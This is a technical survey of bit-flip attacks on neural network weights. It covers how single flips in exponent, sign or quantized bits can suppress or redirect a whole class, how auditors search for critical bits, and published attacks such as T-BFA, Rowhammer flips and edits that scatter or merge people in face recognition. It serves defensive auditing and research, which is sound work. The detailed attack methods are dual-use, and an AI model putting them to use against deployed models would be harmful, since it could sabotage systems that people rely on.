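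A trigger avoids the limit by making the feature larger. If a pattern added to the picture raises the feature from 1.5 to 10, a weight change of 0.64 moves the logit by 6.4, so one flip is enough to overcome a margin of 6. Measured flip counts are consistent with this. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), Bai, Wu and colleagues needed 3.4 flips on average to redirect images carrying a trigger, about half as many as for a single unaltered image. Li and co-authors needed only one flip because they chose the weight first and fitted the trigger to it. None of these results shows that one flip can redirect a whole class of unaltered images in a quantized model.

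The scale matters as much as the number of bits. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights against bit flips, computes a separate scale for each output channel instead of one per layer. Each output channel in the last layer corresponds to a class, so a scale of 0.005 means the largest "stop" weight is 127 × 0.005, or 0.635. If the whole layer shared one scale, a single unusually large weight could make every class easier to attack. For example, if another class had a weight of 1.27, the shared scale would be 0.01, and the same top-bit flip would lower the "stop" logit by 1.92 instead of 0.96.

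From the scale, a defender can calculate a simple safety limit. If an image's margin is greater than

128 × largest scale in the last layer × largest feature value on that image

then no single flip of an 8-bit last-layer weight can mislabel it. (If features can be negative, the largest absolute value takes the place of the largest feature.) A single source image above the limit is enough to show that no such flip can mislabel the entire class, though one could still mislabel most of it. An image below the limit isn't necessarily in danger, since the weight on its strongest feature may not have a bit that moves the logit in the harmful direction.

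Quantization therefore makes single-flip failure less likely, but one flip could still make the network mislabel a whole class that has small margins and one strong feature. Hong and colleagues found no damaging single flip in an 8-bit LeNet-5. However, five of the ten digits have so few test images that mislabeling every image of just one of them would not reach the study's threshold for damage.

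### Biases and earlier layers

A last-layer bias is the simplest case, because no feature multiplies it. If a flip changes the bias of class k by d, logit k changes by d on every image, including those where a weight flip would have no effect because its feature is zero. Suppression succeeds on the whole source class when −d exceeds the largest margin in that class. By the arithmetic alone, flipping the highest exponent bit of a bias of −0.05 in a full-precision model makes the bias so negative that the model never predicts its class, while correctly classified images of other classes keep their labels.

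The same flip in a positive bias gives every image the same label. Smaller increases aren't selective either. In the table, the stop sign's gap to "speed limit" is 6 and the yield sign's is 5, so any increase in the "speed limit" bias that relabels the stop sign also relabels the yield sign. Changing a weight could relabel only the stop sign because the weight's feature was stronger on that image. Liu and colleagues' 2017 single-bias attack isn't selective either, and Bai and colleagues say it doesn't consider stealth.

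The last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18 also has only 1,000 biases, compared with 512,000 weights, so an attacker who depends on a few weak memory cells is far less likely to be able to flip a bit in a bias than in a weight. In a quantized model, the limit of 128 steps doesn't apply to biases stored in a wider format.

A weight in an earlier layer affects the logits through the features. If a flip changes feature j by an amount c, then

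new logit k = old logit k + w(k,j) × c

for every class k at once. The effect on the label depends on how the classes' weights on that feature differ. In the toy classifier, feature 1 has a weight of 0.75 for "stop" and 0.25 for "speed limit". If a flip wipes out this feature on the stop sign, where it was 2.0, "stop" falls from 1.6 to 0.1 and "speed limit" from 1.2 to 0.7, so the label becomes "speed limit". If a flip makes the feature enormous instead, "stop" wins on every image that activates the changed weight. With more classes, the winner would be the class with the largest weight on that feature.

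Hong and colleagues found that positive parameters in the middle layers were more dangerous than negative ones. They attribute this to ReLU, which turns a huge negative result into zero, so the damage is no worse than losing one internal feature. A huge positive result passes through ReLU and affects everything computed from it. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, negative parameters became dangerous too. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so a large negative weight there can still stop the classifier from predicting a class.

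In earlier layers, a single changed weight affects the logits through many paths. A first-layer weight in a typical image classifier belongs to a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. One flip therefore changes the filter's entire output map, which later layers mix into many features. An attacker could in principle find an early weight whose change harms only the source class, but no simple condition on one feature identifies such a weight, so the attacker has to test the effect by running the model.

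Early flips can do severe harm without a large change in value. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) flipped only sign bits, and one or two flips caused a sharp collapse in average accuracy across three modern classifiers on four collections of photographs, including food and cars. Larger models were not consistently safer. For larger networks, this contradicts *Terminal Brain Damage*, which had argued that flipping a sign bit can't do severe harm because it moves a typical parameter by at most 2. The 2025 results concern overall accuracy, so they show how far the effect of a small early change can spread, but not that it can be confined to one class.

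## Searching a model for critical bits

Anyone with a copy of a model can search for its critical bits by testing one bit at a time. This is best done on an offline machine, where a damaged copy can't label anyone's pictures. The auditor first runs the unmodified copy on a set of labeled test images and records the accuracy for each class. They then flip one bit, run the same images, count the labels for each class, restore the bit, and move on to the next one.

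A mistake in restoring one bit can spoil every later test. The program should save each weight's original bits before a flip and write them back afterward. If it instead adds the change and later subtracts it, rounding can lose the original weight: with a change of 10^37, a weight of 0.05 comes back as zero. Comparing a checksum of all the weights with the original every few thousand flips will show whether an old flip is still in place. The model must also run in inference mode, because in training mode some layers update their stored averages with every batch of pictures.

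### What a complete search costs

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights of 32 bits each, so a complete search means about 350 million flips, each followed by a run over the test images. *TreeFI* (2026), a study of ways to test networks with fewer flips, reports one experiment in which 1.56 million weight flips on RepVGG-A0, a compact image classifier, took 49 hours, or about nine flips a second. At that speed, a complete search of ResNet-18 would take about 15 months.

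*TreeFI*'s own method uses the values of the weights to decide which flips to try. On the same network it needed 62,063 flips and just under two hours, and its estimates of how often a flip causes a failure differed from those of the longer campaigns by less than 0.05% on average. An operator can use this failure rate to judge the risk from accidental flips. But an attacker needs only one critical bit, and a sample can easily miss it.

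*ISimDL* (2023) compares guided searches with random sampling. About 80% of the flips a guided search picks cause errors, but the search covers only about 20% of the possible faults. Random sampling can reach every possible fault, though most of the flips it tries are harmless.

### Testing the last layer in full

In the last layer a complete search is cheap, because a flip there changes only one logit. The auditor can run the network once, save every image's features and logits, and calculate the effect of each flip from the saved numbers. For a flip that changes the weight between feature j and class k by an amount d, the steps for each image are:

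1. Take the saved logit of class k and add d × h(j), where h(j) is the image's value for feature j. (For a bias, add d alone.)
2. Find the highest saved logit among the other classes.
3. If the new logit is higher, the label is k. If not, the label is that other class.

The last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18 has 513,000 weights and biases, which allow 16.4 million possible bit flips in the 32-bit format. With 50,000 test images, the auditor has to repeat these steps about 8 × 10^11 times, which a single graphics processor can do in minutes. The shortcut takes one multiplication per image for each flip, while running the whole network would take about 1.8 billion. The saved features and logits take up about 300 megabytes.

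Checking for suppression takes even less computation. For each pair of a class and a feature, the auditor computes just once the largest margin / h(j) among the class's correctly labeled images, then compares that value with how much each flip lowers the weight.

The shortcut follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, but the deployed software may not do that arithmetic exactly. Some quantized models store the logits in 8 bits, so two large logits can become equal. Infinite and undefined values also need separate treatment. The auditor should rerun every flip that looks dangerous, and a sample of those that don't, on the deployed software.

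For earlier layers, the auditor can save the inputs to the layer under test and rerun the network only from that layer onward. This saves a lot of time near the end of the network but almost none near the beginning, so for most layers the auditor has to choose which bits to try.

### A survey of 19 networks

Hong and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019 and solved it by testing small networks completely and large ones by sampling. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative drop of more than 0.1 in overall accuracy. ("Parameters" here include biases and the stored averages of normalization layers as well as weights.)

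| Data set | Networks | Parameters tested | Bits tried in each | Images per flip | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | all | all 32 | 10,000 | 45–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | all | 8 exponent bits | 1,000 | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 20,000 at random, five times | top exponent bit | 5,000 | 41–49% |

They estimated that a complete search of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would take 942 days on their computing cluster. That looks too low if each flip is tested on all 50,000 validation images. Trying all 4.4 billion bits in 942 days means 54 flips a second, so the cluster would have to label 2.7 million images a second, far more than its 488 machines and their graphics processors could manage. The estimate probably assumes a shorter test for each flip.

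In 18 of the 19 networks, the share of vulnerable parameters was between 40% and 51%. This fits with ReLU protecting most negative parameters, since roughly half of a network's parameters are positive. The exception was an MNIST network with PReLU, which lets negative values through. Its share was 99.2%, compared with 50.2% when the same network used ReLU. Doubling the layers' width hardly changed the share. Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques that keep parameters small, lowered it by at most 6.3%.

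The top exponent bit did most of the damage. In LeNet-5, 28,879 parameters were vulnerable and 28,902 flips were harmful, so almost every vulnerable parameter had only one dangerous bit. All of these flips turned a 0 into a 1. The researchers published counts by direction for five networks, and in none of them did a flip from 1 to 0 reach the threshold. (One of the five columns seems to carry the wrong name. It lists 314,768 harmful flips for a network with 363,630 vulnerable parameters, which is impossible, but the number fits a variant with 314,745.)

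An auditor shouldn't conclude that flips from 1 to 0 are safe. They shrink a weight or change its sign, and shrinking a weight was enough to make the toy classifier mislabel the stop sign. The threshold of 0.1 is also too high to detect the loss of a single ImageNet class.

Most of the flips in the survey probably ruined the classifier as a whole. In ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and InceptionV3, about half of the sampled parameters were still vulnerable when the researchers raised the threshold to a relative drop of 0.8. On ImageNet, that is equivalent to losing 800 average classes. The researchers write in their introduction that all 19 networks had parameters that could cause a drop of over 90%, but in the abstract they claim this only for most.

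Their sample of 20,000 parameters is large enough to estimate a share near 50% with a sampling error of less than one percentage point, but it is a poor way to find rare bits. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, of which 2,048 are the last-layer weights for any one class, so a random sample of 20,000 would contain one or two of those weights on average. It would also contain few weights from small layers, some of which are fragile. *SANAI* measured the fragility of each layer in several networks, and every network had a few early or narrow layers that were fragile but held few weights. An auditor who samples should therefore draw a fixed number of weights from each layer.

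### One chosen image from each class

For their test on single images, with its limit of 0.05 on the relative accuracy drop, Hong and colleagues took one image from each class and used three networks: their small MNIST network, LeNet-5 and an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each pair of original and wrong class, they counted how many parameters could give the image that wrong label within the limit. They single out five pairs:

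| Network | Class of the image | Wrong label | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 4 | 6 | 141 |
| Small MNIST network | 6 | 0 | 209 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | bird | cat | 6,000 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | cat | frog | 3,000 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | frog | cat | 8,000 |

These may be counts of parameters or of bits. The researchers call them parameters in the text but bits in the figure caption. The two counts could differ because several bits of the same parameter might each change the label.

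A count of 209 means that 209 parameters could change the label of one particular picture of a 6. It doesn't measure how those flips affected any other 6. If the chosen picture had a small margin, a flip with a small effect could mislabel it and leave the labels of nearly all other 6s unchanged.

The accuracy limit makes the counts even less informative about whole classes, because on these ten-class problems it would normally have excluded any flip that removed a class. A low count for a pair of classes is therefore not evidence that few bits can remove the class.

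To extend this test to a whole class, the experimenter would have to use many images from that class, look for flips that mislabel all of them, and apply the accuracy limit only to the other classes.

### Ranking bits by gradient

A search can also try the most promising bits first. The usual ranking starts from the loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct labels. A calculation from ordinary training, the backward pass, finds the gradient of this loss for every weight. The number format fixes what each flip does to a weight, so one backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible flip:

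estimated change in loss = gradient × (new weight − old weight)

Guo and colleagues rank the bits of language models by the absolute value of this product. They check each layer's weights from the largest gradient to the smallest, and stop once the gradient times the largest change they allow in that layer is too small to add a new candidate to their list. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a paper on defending models, uses the size of the gradient alone, which leaves out how far the flip moves the weight.

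In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan developed a search that combines ranking with measurement. For each layer, the program flips the top-ranked bit, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then flips the bit that raised the loss most and repeats the process. This finds bits that harm the whole model. To find bits that make the model mislabel one class, an auditor should calculate the loss on images of that class. Rakin and colleagues later adapted their loss to chosen classes.

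The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, but a flip that multiplies the weight by 2^128 moves it far from that value. If an image of a stop sign has a margin of 20, the probability of "stop" rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient is zero for every weight that feeds the "stop" logit. The estimated effect of flipping any bit in those weights is then also zero, even for flips that would make the logit hugely negative. If every image of the class has a margin this large, the weights most able to remove the class rank last. Ranking by the effect on the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem, because the margin still changes with the weight even when the margin is large.

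ReLU can hide dangerous weights in earlier layers from a gradient-based search. If an internal feature is negative before ReLU on every test image, small changes to the weights that produce it don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. A bit flip that raises one of those weights to 10^37 can still make the feature positive and dominate every value calculated from it.

Estimates can also be far too high. Suppose an internal feature has the value 2 and a flip changes one of the weights used to compute it to −10^37. The estimated effect is proportional to 10^37, but ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the feature falls by only 2. Bits with high estimates are still worth testing, but those with low estimates aren't necessarily safe.

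### Two searches for general damage

*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) applies gradient ranking to 32-bit weights. Deep Neural Lesion, the method in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (journal version, March 2026), needs no real images and can work without gradients. Both methods are designed to reduce overall accuracy with as few flips as possible, and neither searches for flips that make the model mislabel a whole class.

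| | Impactful Bit-Flip Search | Deep Neural Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 128 labeled images | none, or one random input |
| Bit flipped | top exponent bit | sign bit |
| Ranking | size of weight × gradient | size of weight, in the first ten layers |
| Main test | two MNIST networks | 48 ImageNet networks |
| Relative drop after one flip | 0.82 and 0.87 | ResNet-50: 0.066 with no data, 0.994 with one random input |
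| Relative drop after more flips | 0.90 and 0.88 after 15 | ResNet-50: 0.997 after eight, with no data |

Levy and colleagues get their ranking by treating the top exponent bit as if it could vary smoothly between 0 and 1. This gives a slope of about 89 times the product of the weight and its gradient, although a real flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. For that bit, the error is the same factor for every weight, so it matters only when the method compares different bit positions. For the exponent bit worth 8, for example, the formula gives a change of 5.5 times the weight, but a real flip from 0 to 1 changes the weight by 255 times its value.

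The smaller network has about 50,000 weights, so the researchers could check the ranking by flipping each top exponent bit in turn. The most damaging flip caused a relative drop of 0.88, and the ranking found one that caused 0.87. On MNIST, a relative drop of about 0.9 reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. The researchers also tested a variant that allowed only flips that kept each weight within its original range. A single such flip had no measurable effect, and the attack needed 140 flips to reach relative drops of 0.88 and 0.90.

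Levy and colleagues' random baseline is hard to reconcile with the 2019 survey. They flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight, repeated this 15 times for each network, and report a drop of 0.00. In the survey, the same flip was harmful in more than 40% of the parameters of most networks. At that rate, the chance of 15 harmless flips in a row is less than one in a thousand. Levy and colleagues don't discuss the difference, so their baseline isn't good evidence that accidental exponent flips are harmless.

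As a rule of thumb, Deep Neural Lesion targets large weights in the early layers. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its magnitude, and an error in an early layer passes through the rest of the network. In ShuffleNetV2, a small ImageNet classifier, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network lowered accuracy by 0.13% in relative terms, compared with 93.9% for the largest weight in the first ten layers.

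The method flips at most one weight in each convolution kernel, the small filter that an early layer moves across the picture, because a second flip can partly cancel the first. In MobileNetV3, two flips caused a relative drop of 81%. Adding a third flip in the same kernel reduced the drop to 47%, while adding it in a different kernel increased the drop to 94%. Testing bits one at a time therefore can't predict the combined effect of several flips.

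If the attacker can also run one random input forward and backward through the model, the method adds a gradient term to the ranking. With this term, a single flip lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4%, compared with 6.6% without it. Ten flips lowered accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 ImageNet networks. Even 100,000 randomly chosen sign flips had no consistent effect.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to quantized models. The researchers report flip counts for 8-bit models in one table and for full-precision models in another, but the networks that appear in both tables have identical figures. They also say that flipping the sign bit negates a weight, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of two's complement integers.

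Abumandour and colleagues used 8-bit weights to test a related attack, B3FA, which also picks the top bits of large weights. No run reached a 10% relative loss of accuracy. But only a few of the chosen bits could flip in the simulated memory, so the test doesn't show that such flips are harmless.

An audit of a floating-point model should check both sign and exponent bits. Deep Neural Lesion compared the two in 11 image classifiers, using ten flips of each kind per model. Flipping sign bits did more damage in six of the classifiers, and flipping top exponent bits did more in the other five.

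A search for general damage can also discard the flips that matter to one class. In the ShuffleNetV2 test, two sign flips in the last five layers lowered accuracy by 0.19% in relative terms. This is small beside 93.9%, but on ImageNet it is about as much as the model would lose by mislabeling every image in two average classes. The loss may have been spread over many classes, but only counting the errors in each class would show this.

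### An audit record for one bit

The auditor should be able to repeat any flip later and show what it did. Test software can help make flips repeatable. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a tool that generates all the faults for a run in advance and lets the user set which layer types and bit positions they may affect. The record below is for the −0.05 weight from the previous section, with invented test results.

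| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | checksum of the deployed file; 32-bit floating point |
| Location | last layer, weight between feature 17 and "stop", top exponent bit |
| Stored bits, in hexadecimal | BD4CCCCD before, FD4CCCCD after |
| Value | −0.05 before, −1.7 × 10^37 after |
| Correct "stop" images | 480 of 500 before, 3 of 500 after |
| Correct "speed limit" images | 470 of 500 before, 472 of 500 after |
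| Correct "yield" images | 465 of 500 before, 465 of 500 after |
| Labels of the 500 stop signs after the flip | 401 speed limit, 96 yield, 3 stop |
| Numerical errors | "stop" logit of minus infinity on 2 images; no undefined values; no crash |

The flip suppresses the "stop" class without giving every image the same wrong label. If feature 17 is zero on the three stop signs that are still classified correctly, the flip can't affect them, or any other stop sign where that feature is zero. The two extra correct speed limit signs are images that the undamaged model had labeled "stop".

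Testing too few images can make a dangerous flip look safe. Suppose a flip mislabels 90% of a class and the auditor tests five images. The chance that at least one still gets the right label is 41%, so an auditor who reports only flips with no survivors would often miss this one. Reporting every large fall in a class's accuracy and then retesting on more images is safer. (Having no survivors among five images proves little either, as the earlier bound on the surviving share shows.)

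The auditor's program also has to prepare images the same way the deployed system does. In Hong and colleagues' ImageNet tests, VGG16 scored 79.5% on the full validation set but 64.3% on a random tenth of it. The other four networks also scored lower on a random tenth, by four to six points. Chance would explain only one or two points. A gap like this may mean that the program resizes or scales images differently from the deployed system, so the margins it measures may also be wrong.

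The auditor has to test the number format the deployed model uses. A developer may train a model in 32-bit floating point and deploy an 8-bit version whose weights have no exponent bits, so a list of dangerous exponent bits from the original would not help protect it. *Special Session* (2021) simulated memory faults in 8-bit weights and found that flipping the sign bit did more damage than flipping lower bits.

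An auditor who copies an attacker's search can also miss critical bits. *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacking language models, considers only flips that keep a weight within its layer's normal range. Under that rule, the auditor would never test the flip in the record above. A test program that skips crashed runs will also miss critical bits, since a crash is a failure of the deployed system too.

Finally, an audit of the weights doesn't cover the program that uses them. *ObfusBFA* points out that flipping one bit of an instruction can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", so the program takes the wrong branch even though no weight has changed.

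## Published attacks on a whole class with unaltered images

The earliest published attacks on unaltered images, from 2017, changed whole parameters. By 2020 researchers had made a classifier mislabel every tested image of a class by flipping a single bit, though the flip also caused many errors in other classes.

### Changing one bias

In 2017, Liu and colleagues described two methods, which Bai and colleagues call the single bias attack and the gradient descent attack. The single bias attack raises the bias of the target class until the classifier outputs that class. This also makes the classifier mislabel many images of other classes, so Zehavi and colleagues call it completely non-stealthy. The gradient descent attack spreads the change over many parameters, which lets the attacker keep more of the other labels correct.

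Changing one parameter can take many bit flips. Raising a 32-bit bias from 0.1 to exactly 10 takes 19 flips. An attacker who accepts any value from 8 up to 16 still needs six.

Rakin and colleagues list the single bias attack at one bit flip and the gradient descent attack at 198, both on full-precision models, but these figures probably count modified parameters rather than bits. The same column gives "more than 2,565" for the attack from *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), a paper that counts modified parameters.

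According to the comparison, both of Liu and colleagues' attacks succeeded on all 100 test images. Accuracy afterward was 60.0% for the single bias attack and 81.66% for the gradient descent attack. But the comparison doesn't make clear whether the 100 images came from one class, or whether one change mislabeled all of them, so it can't show that changing one bias, let alone flipping one bit, made the classifier mislabel a whole class. *Fault Sneaking Attack* reports that Liu and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 3.86% on MNIST and 2.35% on CIFAR, presumably for the gradient descent version.

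### Three objectives and their losses

T-BFA, the targeted bit-flip attack that Rakin and colleagues published in 2020, works on quantized models and has three variants. The all-to-one attack makes the model label images of every class as one target class. The one-to-one attack does this to images of a single source class, without constraining how the model labels other classes. The stealthy one-to-one attack adds a penalty for errors on those other classes.

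All three use cross-entropy, the loss that training usually lowers for correct labels by adjusting weights. For one image and one label, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. T-BFA flips bits to lower this loss for a wrong label. If a model gives a stop sign a 1% probability of being a speed limit sign, the loss for "speed limit" is 4.6. A flip that raises the probability to 90% lowers the loss to 0.1.

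The variants differ in which images they count and which label they use:

| Variant | Loss on source images | Loss on other images |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | −ln p(target), with every class as a source | none left to count |
| One-to-one | −ln p(target) | not counted |
| Stealthy one-to-one | −ln p(target) | −ln p(correct label) |

A flip that makes the classifier label every image a speed limit sign can score as well on the one-to-one loss as a flip that mislabels only stop signs. The stealthy loss distinguishes between the two, but only on the images in the attacker's sample. The researchers used 500 source images and 500 others on CIFAR-10, but only 25 of each on ImageNet. Those 25 other images can cover at most 25 of the 999 other classes, and errors on the remaining classes don't increase the loss.

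### How the search chooses each bit

The search keeps the number of flips low by adding one at a time, since none of the losses includes that number. It adapts the researchers' 2019 search to lower the loss instead of raising it. In each round, it considers the bits in each layer whose flips should lower the loss and tries the one with the highest gradient. It then keeps the flip that gives the lowest measured loss. The search stops when the attack success rate exceeds 99.99% or stays the same for three rounds.

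The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight multiplied by the bit's place value and the layer's step size. The top bit of a weight therefore has the largest gradient, but flipping it may move the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose a lower "stop" weight would help the attacker. A weight stored as 20 drops by 128 steps, to −108, when its top bit flips from 0 to 1. A weight stored as −30 already has a 1 there, so flipping it would raise the weight, and a single flip of another bit can lower it by at most 64 steps, to −94.

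In each round, the search tries about one bit per layer. For ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network with about 270,000 weights, that is about 20 of roughly 2.2 million weight bits. The search also never reverses a flip. Its flip counts are therefore upper limits on the number needed. Where it used three flips, flipping a single bit that it never tried might have been enough.

### One flip that redirects a class

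The all-to-one attack needed an average of 5.1 bit flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 3.0 on VGG-11, a larger network. Both networks then gave every image the same label, which left them at 10% accuracy.

Rakin and colleagues tried the one-to-one attack on ResNet-20 with all 90 combinations of source and target class, five times each. They report a 100% success rate for every pair on 500 source images that the search hadn't used to choose bits. The average number of flips ranged from 1.0 to 7.4.

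For nine pairs the average was exactly 1.0. An average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2, so rounding can't hide a longer run, and every one of the five runs must have used a single flip. In 17 more pairs the average was above 1 but below 2, which means that at least one run succeeded with one flip. The source class in these 26 pairs is always airplane, automobile, dog, frog or horse. (The paper numbers the classes, and the names here follow CIFAR-10's standard order.)

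One of the nine pairs is horse to airplane. The table lists the other eight, along with accuracy on the 9,000 test images outside the source class.

| Source class | Target class | Accuracy on other classes before | After one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Frog | 91.8% | 65.2% |
| Automobile | Airplane | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| Automobile | Cat | 91.4% | 71.2% |
| Automobile | Ship | 91.4% | 76.1% |
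| Dog | Bird | 92.5% | 65.1% |
| Frog | Airplane | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| Frog | Bird | 91.7% | 68.2% |
| Frog | Cat | 91.7% | 70.0% |

Here, a single bit flip caused class-wide misclassification without a trigger or altered images. The success rate on the test images determined when each attack stopped, but in a one-flip run the search had already chosen the bit using other images. The researchers made these flips in software.

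The flips also greatly reduced accuracy on the other nine classes. In the mildest case, automobile to ship, it fell by 15 points, which is equivalent to getting every image wrong in another one and a half classes. In the worst case, dog to bird, the loss was equivalent to more than two and a half classes. Even in the mildest case, overall accuracy would fall from 91.9% to about 68%, so any operator who tested the model would notice.

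ResNet-20's last layer receives only zero or positive features, so a last-layer flip that only lowered the source logit could not have caused that damage. Correctly labeled images of other classes would have kept their labels. Each of these flips must therefore have raised another logit, most likely the target's, or changed an earlier layer. The researchers don't report which bits they flipped.

ResNet-20 may be easier to attack than larger networks because its last layer receives 64 features, compared with 512 in ResNet-18, so each feature tends to account for more of the margin. The researchers also used a single scale for each layer, which can make flips more damaging.

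A class's accuracy was a poor guide to how easily the attack could redirect it, so high accuracy isn't a good reason for an auditor to skip a class. In Rakin and colleagues' results, automobile had the highest accuracy before the attack, at 97.0%, but it was also the easiest source class, needing an average of 1.4 flips across the nine targets. Ship started at 95.5% and needed an average of 5.2.

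Some of the other numbers in the paper may be unreliable. The comparison of methods lists 3.2 flips and 10% accuracy for the one-to-one attack, but the three ResNet-20 pairs that averaged 3.2 flips kept between 27% and 38% accuracy. A table on bit widths in the preprint lists an average of 2.2 flips for airplane to truck with no variation between runs, which is impossible because each run flips a whole number of bits. The main chart shows 1.8 flips and much lower accuracy for the same pair. The researchers have published their code, so anyone relying on the one-flip results can rerun them.

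### What the stealthy variant preserves

The stealthy loss reduced the damage for some pairs of classes but did little for others. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy outside the source class ranged from 31.3% to 88.3% for ResNet-20 and from 48.3% to 90.1% for VGG-11. The success rate on source images was above 97% for ResNet-20 and between 93% and 99% for VGG-11. Most pairs needed fewer than ten flips, and every bit the search chose was in the last layer. In the best result on ResNet-20, an average of 12.2 flips caused 99.3% of the source images to be mislabeled, while accuracy on the other classes was 88.3%.

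So "stealthy" describes what the attacker optimized for. A model left at 31% accuracy is obviously broken.

On ImageNet, the researchers tested one randomly chosen pair, hen to goose, on three 8-bit networks. Each cell below gives the average number of bit flips over three runs and the network's accuracy afterward on all 50,000 validation images.

| Network and original accuracy | All-to-one | One-to-one | Stealthy one-to-one |
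|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 69.23% | 32.6 flips, 0.23% | 16.7 flips, 32.13% | 27.3 flips, 59.48% |
| ResNet-34, 75.5% | 21 flips, 0.1% | 9.3 flips, 23.74% | 40.3 flips, 58.33% |
| MobileNetV2, 72.01% | 17.3 flips, 0.1% | 13 flips, 1.19% | 45.3 flips, 33.99% |

In their abstract, Rakin and colleagues report the stealthy attack on ResNet-18, which flipped 27 of 88 million bits and left validation accuracy at 59.35%. The model labeled all 25 test images of hens as geese. The number of flips varied widely, averaging 27.3 with a standard deviation of 16.7. On MobileNetV2, the attack succeeded 98.67% of the time, which is consistent with one failure in 75 tests across three runs.

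The ResNet-18 attack is more selective than its one-to-one version, which reduced accuracy to 32%, but it's hard to call it stealthy. It caused about 4,900 extra errors, nearly all on other classes. If the flips were all in the last-layer weights for hen and goose, nearly all of those errors would be images newly labeled "goose", though the collection has only 50 images of geese. Someone counting how often the model uses each label would notice that immediately. The researchers don't report errors by class, so the errors could have been more spread out.

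A test on a real computer came closer to selective failure with very few flips. Two Rowhammer flips in VGG-11 made it label 98.6% of the 500 trucks as automobiles, but accuracy on the other classes still fell from 91.3% to 80.6%.

### Scattering or merging people in a face-recognition model

Zehavi and colleagues attacked face recognition systems much more selectively, but their attack requires a far larger edit to the network. These systems have no fixed list of classes. The network turns each photograph into a vector of 512 features, and the system judges that two photographs show the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough. The system fails to recognize a person when it stops matching their photographs to one another.

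To cause this, the attacker averages the vectors of some photographs of the person and scales the average to length 1. Call the result u. The attacker then removes the part of every feature vector v that points along u:

new v = v − (v · u) × u

Vectors from photographs of the chosen person nearly coincide with u, so removing their component along u leaves very little, and the remainders point in all directions. With three features, suppose u is (0, 0, 1) and two photographs of the person give (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which are about 11 degrees apart. Removing the third coordinate leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions. Other people's vectors have only a small component along u, so they hardly change.

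Merging two people works the same way, except that the attacker removes the direction from one person's average vector to the other's. This moves both averages to the point halfway between them. The projection also increases the angles between each person's photographs, so the attacker stretches the vectors along the shared direction by a factor of about 1.4 to bring them back within the matching threshold.

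Both operations and the network's last layer are linear, so the attacker can multiply the operations into the existing weight matrix without adding a layer or retraining. The method needs no gradients and no photographs of anyone else.

The researchers averaged the results of 100 attacks for each setting below. The success rate is the share of photograph pairs that get the wrong answer. After scattering, that means two pictures of one person fail to match, and after merging, it means pictures of two different people match. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs from standard test sets.

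| Training data and test set | Accuracy before | Scattering: accuracy after, success | Merging: accuracy after, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32%, 97.41% | 99.30%, 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33%, 97.67% | 98.33%, 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69%, 99.48% | 94.66%, 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68%, 99.53% | 92.74%, 67.52% |

SLLFW pairs different people who look alike, so the system needs a stricter threshold to tell them apart. The stricter threshold makes it easier to stop one person's photographs from matching and harder to make two people match. Making two people match was no harder when they looked very different. After the attack, photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time. Zehavi and colleagues report that an earlier weight attack on face recognition, by Dumford and Scheirer,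 had an average success rate of about 37%.

One model can hold several edits. After the researchers scattered ten celebrities one after another, the attack's success rate for each was still between 96.39% and 97.81%, and the model's accuracy was 98.87%.

These results show that a change confined to the last layer can be very selective. But the projection changes practically every weight in that layer, so the results aren't evidence about a single flip. The researchers tested FaceNet, whose last layer has 512 outputs and more than 712 inputs, so the edit covers over 364,000 weights and probably millions of bits. They imagine an attacker who downloads a public model, edits it, and uploads it again as a fine-tuned version. An attacker using Rowhammer couldn't realistically make an edit that large.

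Removing a direction lowers the rank of the weight matrix (the number of independent directions it can output) by one, which can reveal the edit. The researchers also describe a variant that restores the rank by adding an unrelated direction, so a normal rank doesn't prove that a model hasn't been edited.

### Exactly one flip and no trigger

Later work on single flips has mostly pursued other goals. The one-bit backdoors in two papers by Li and colleagues need a trigger, and the attack by Dong and colleagues requires access to training. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* measures the collapse of overall accuracy.

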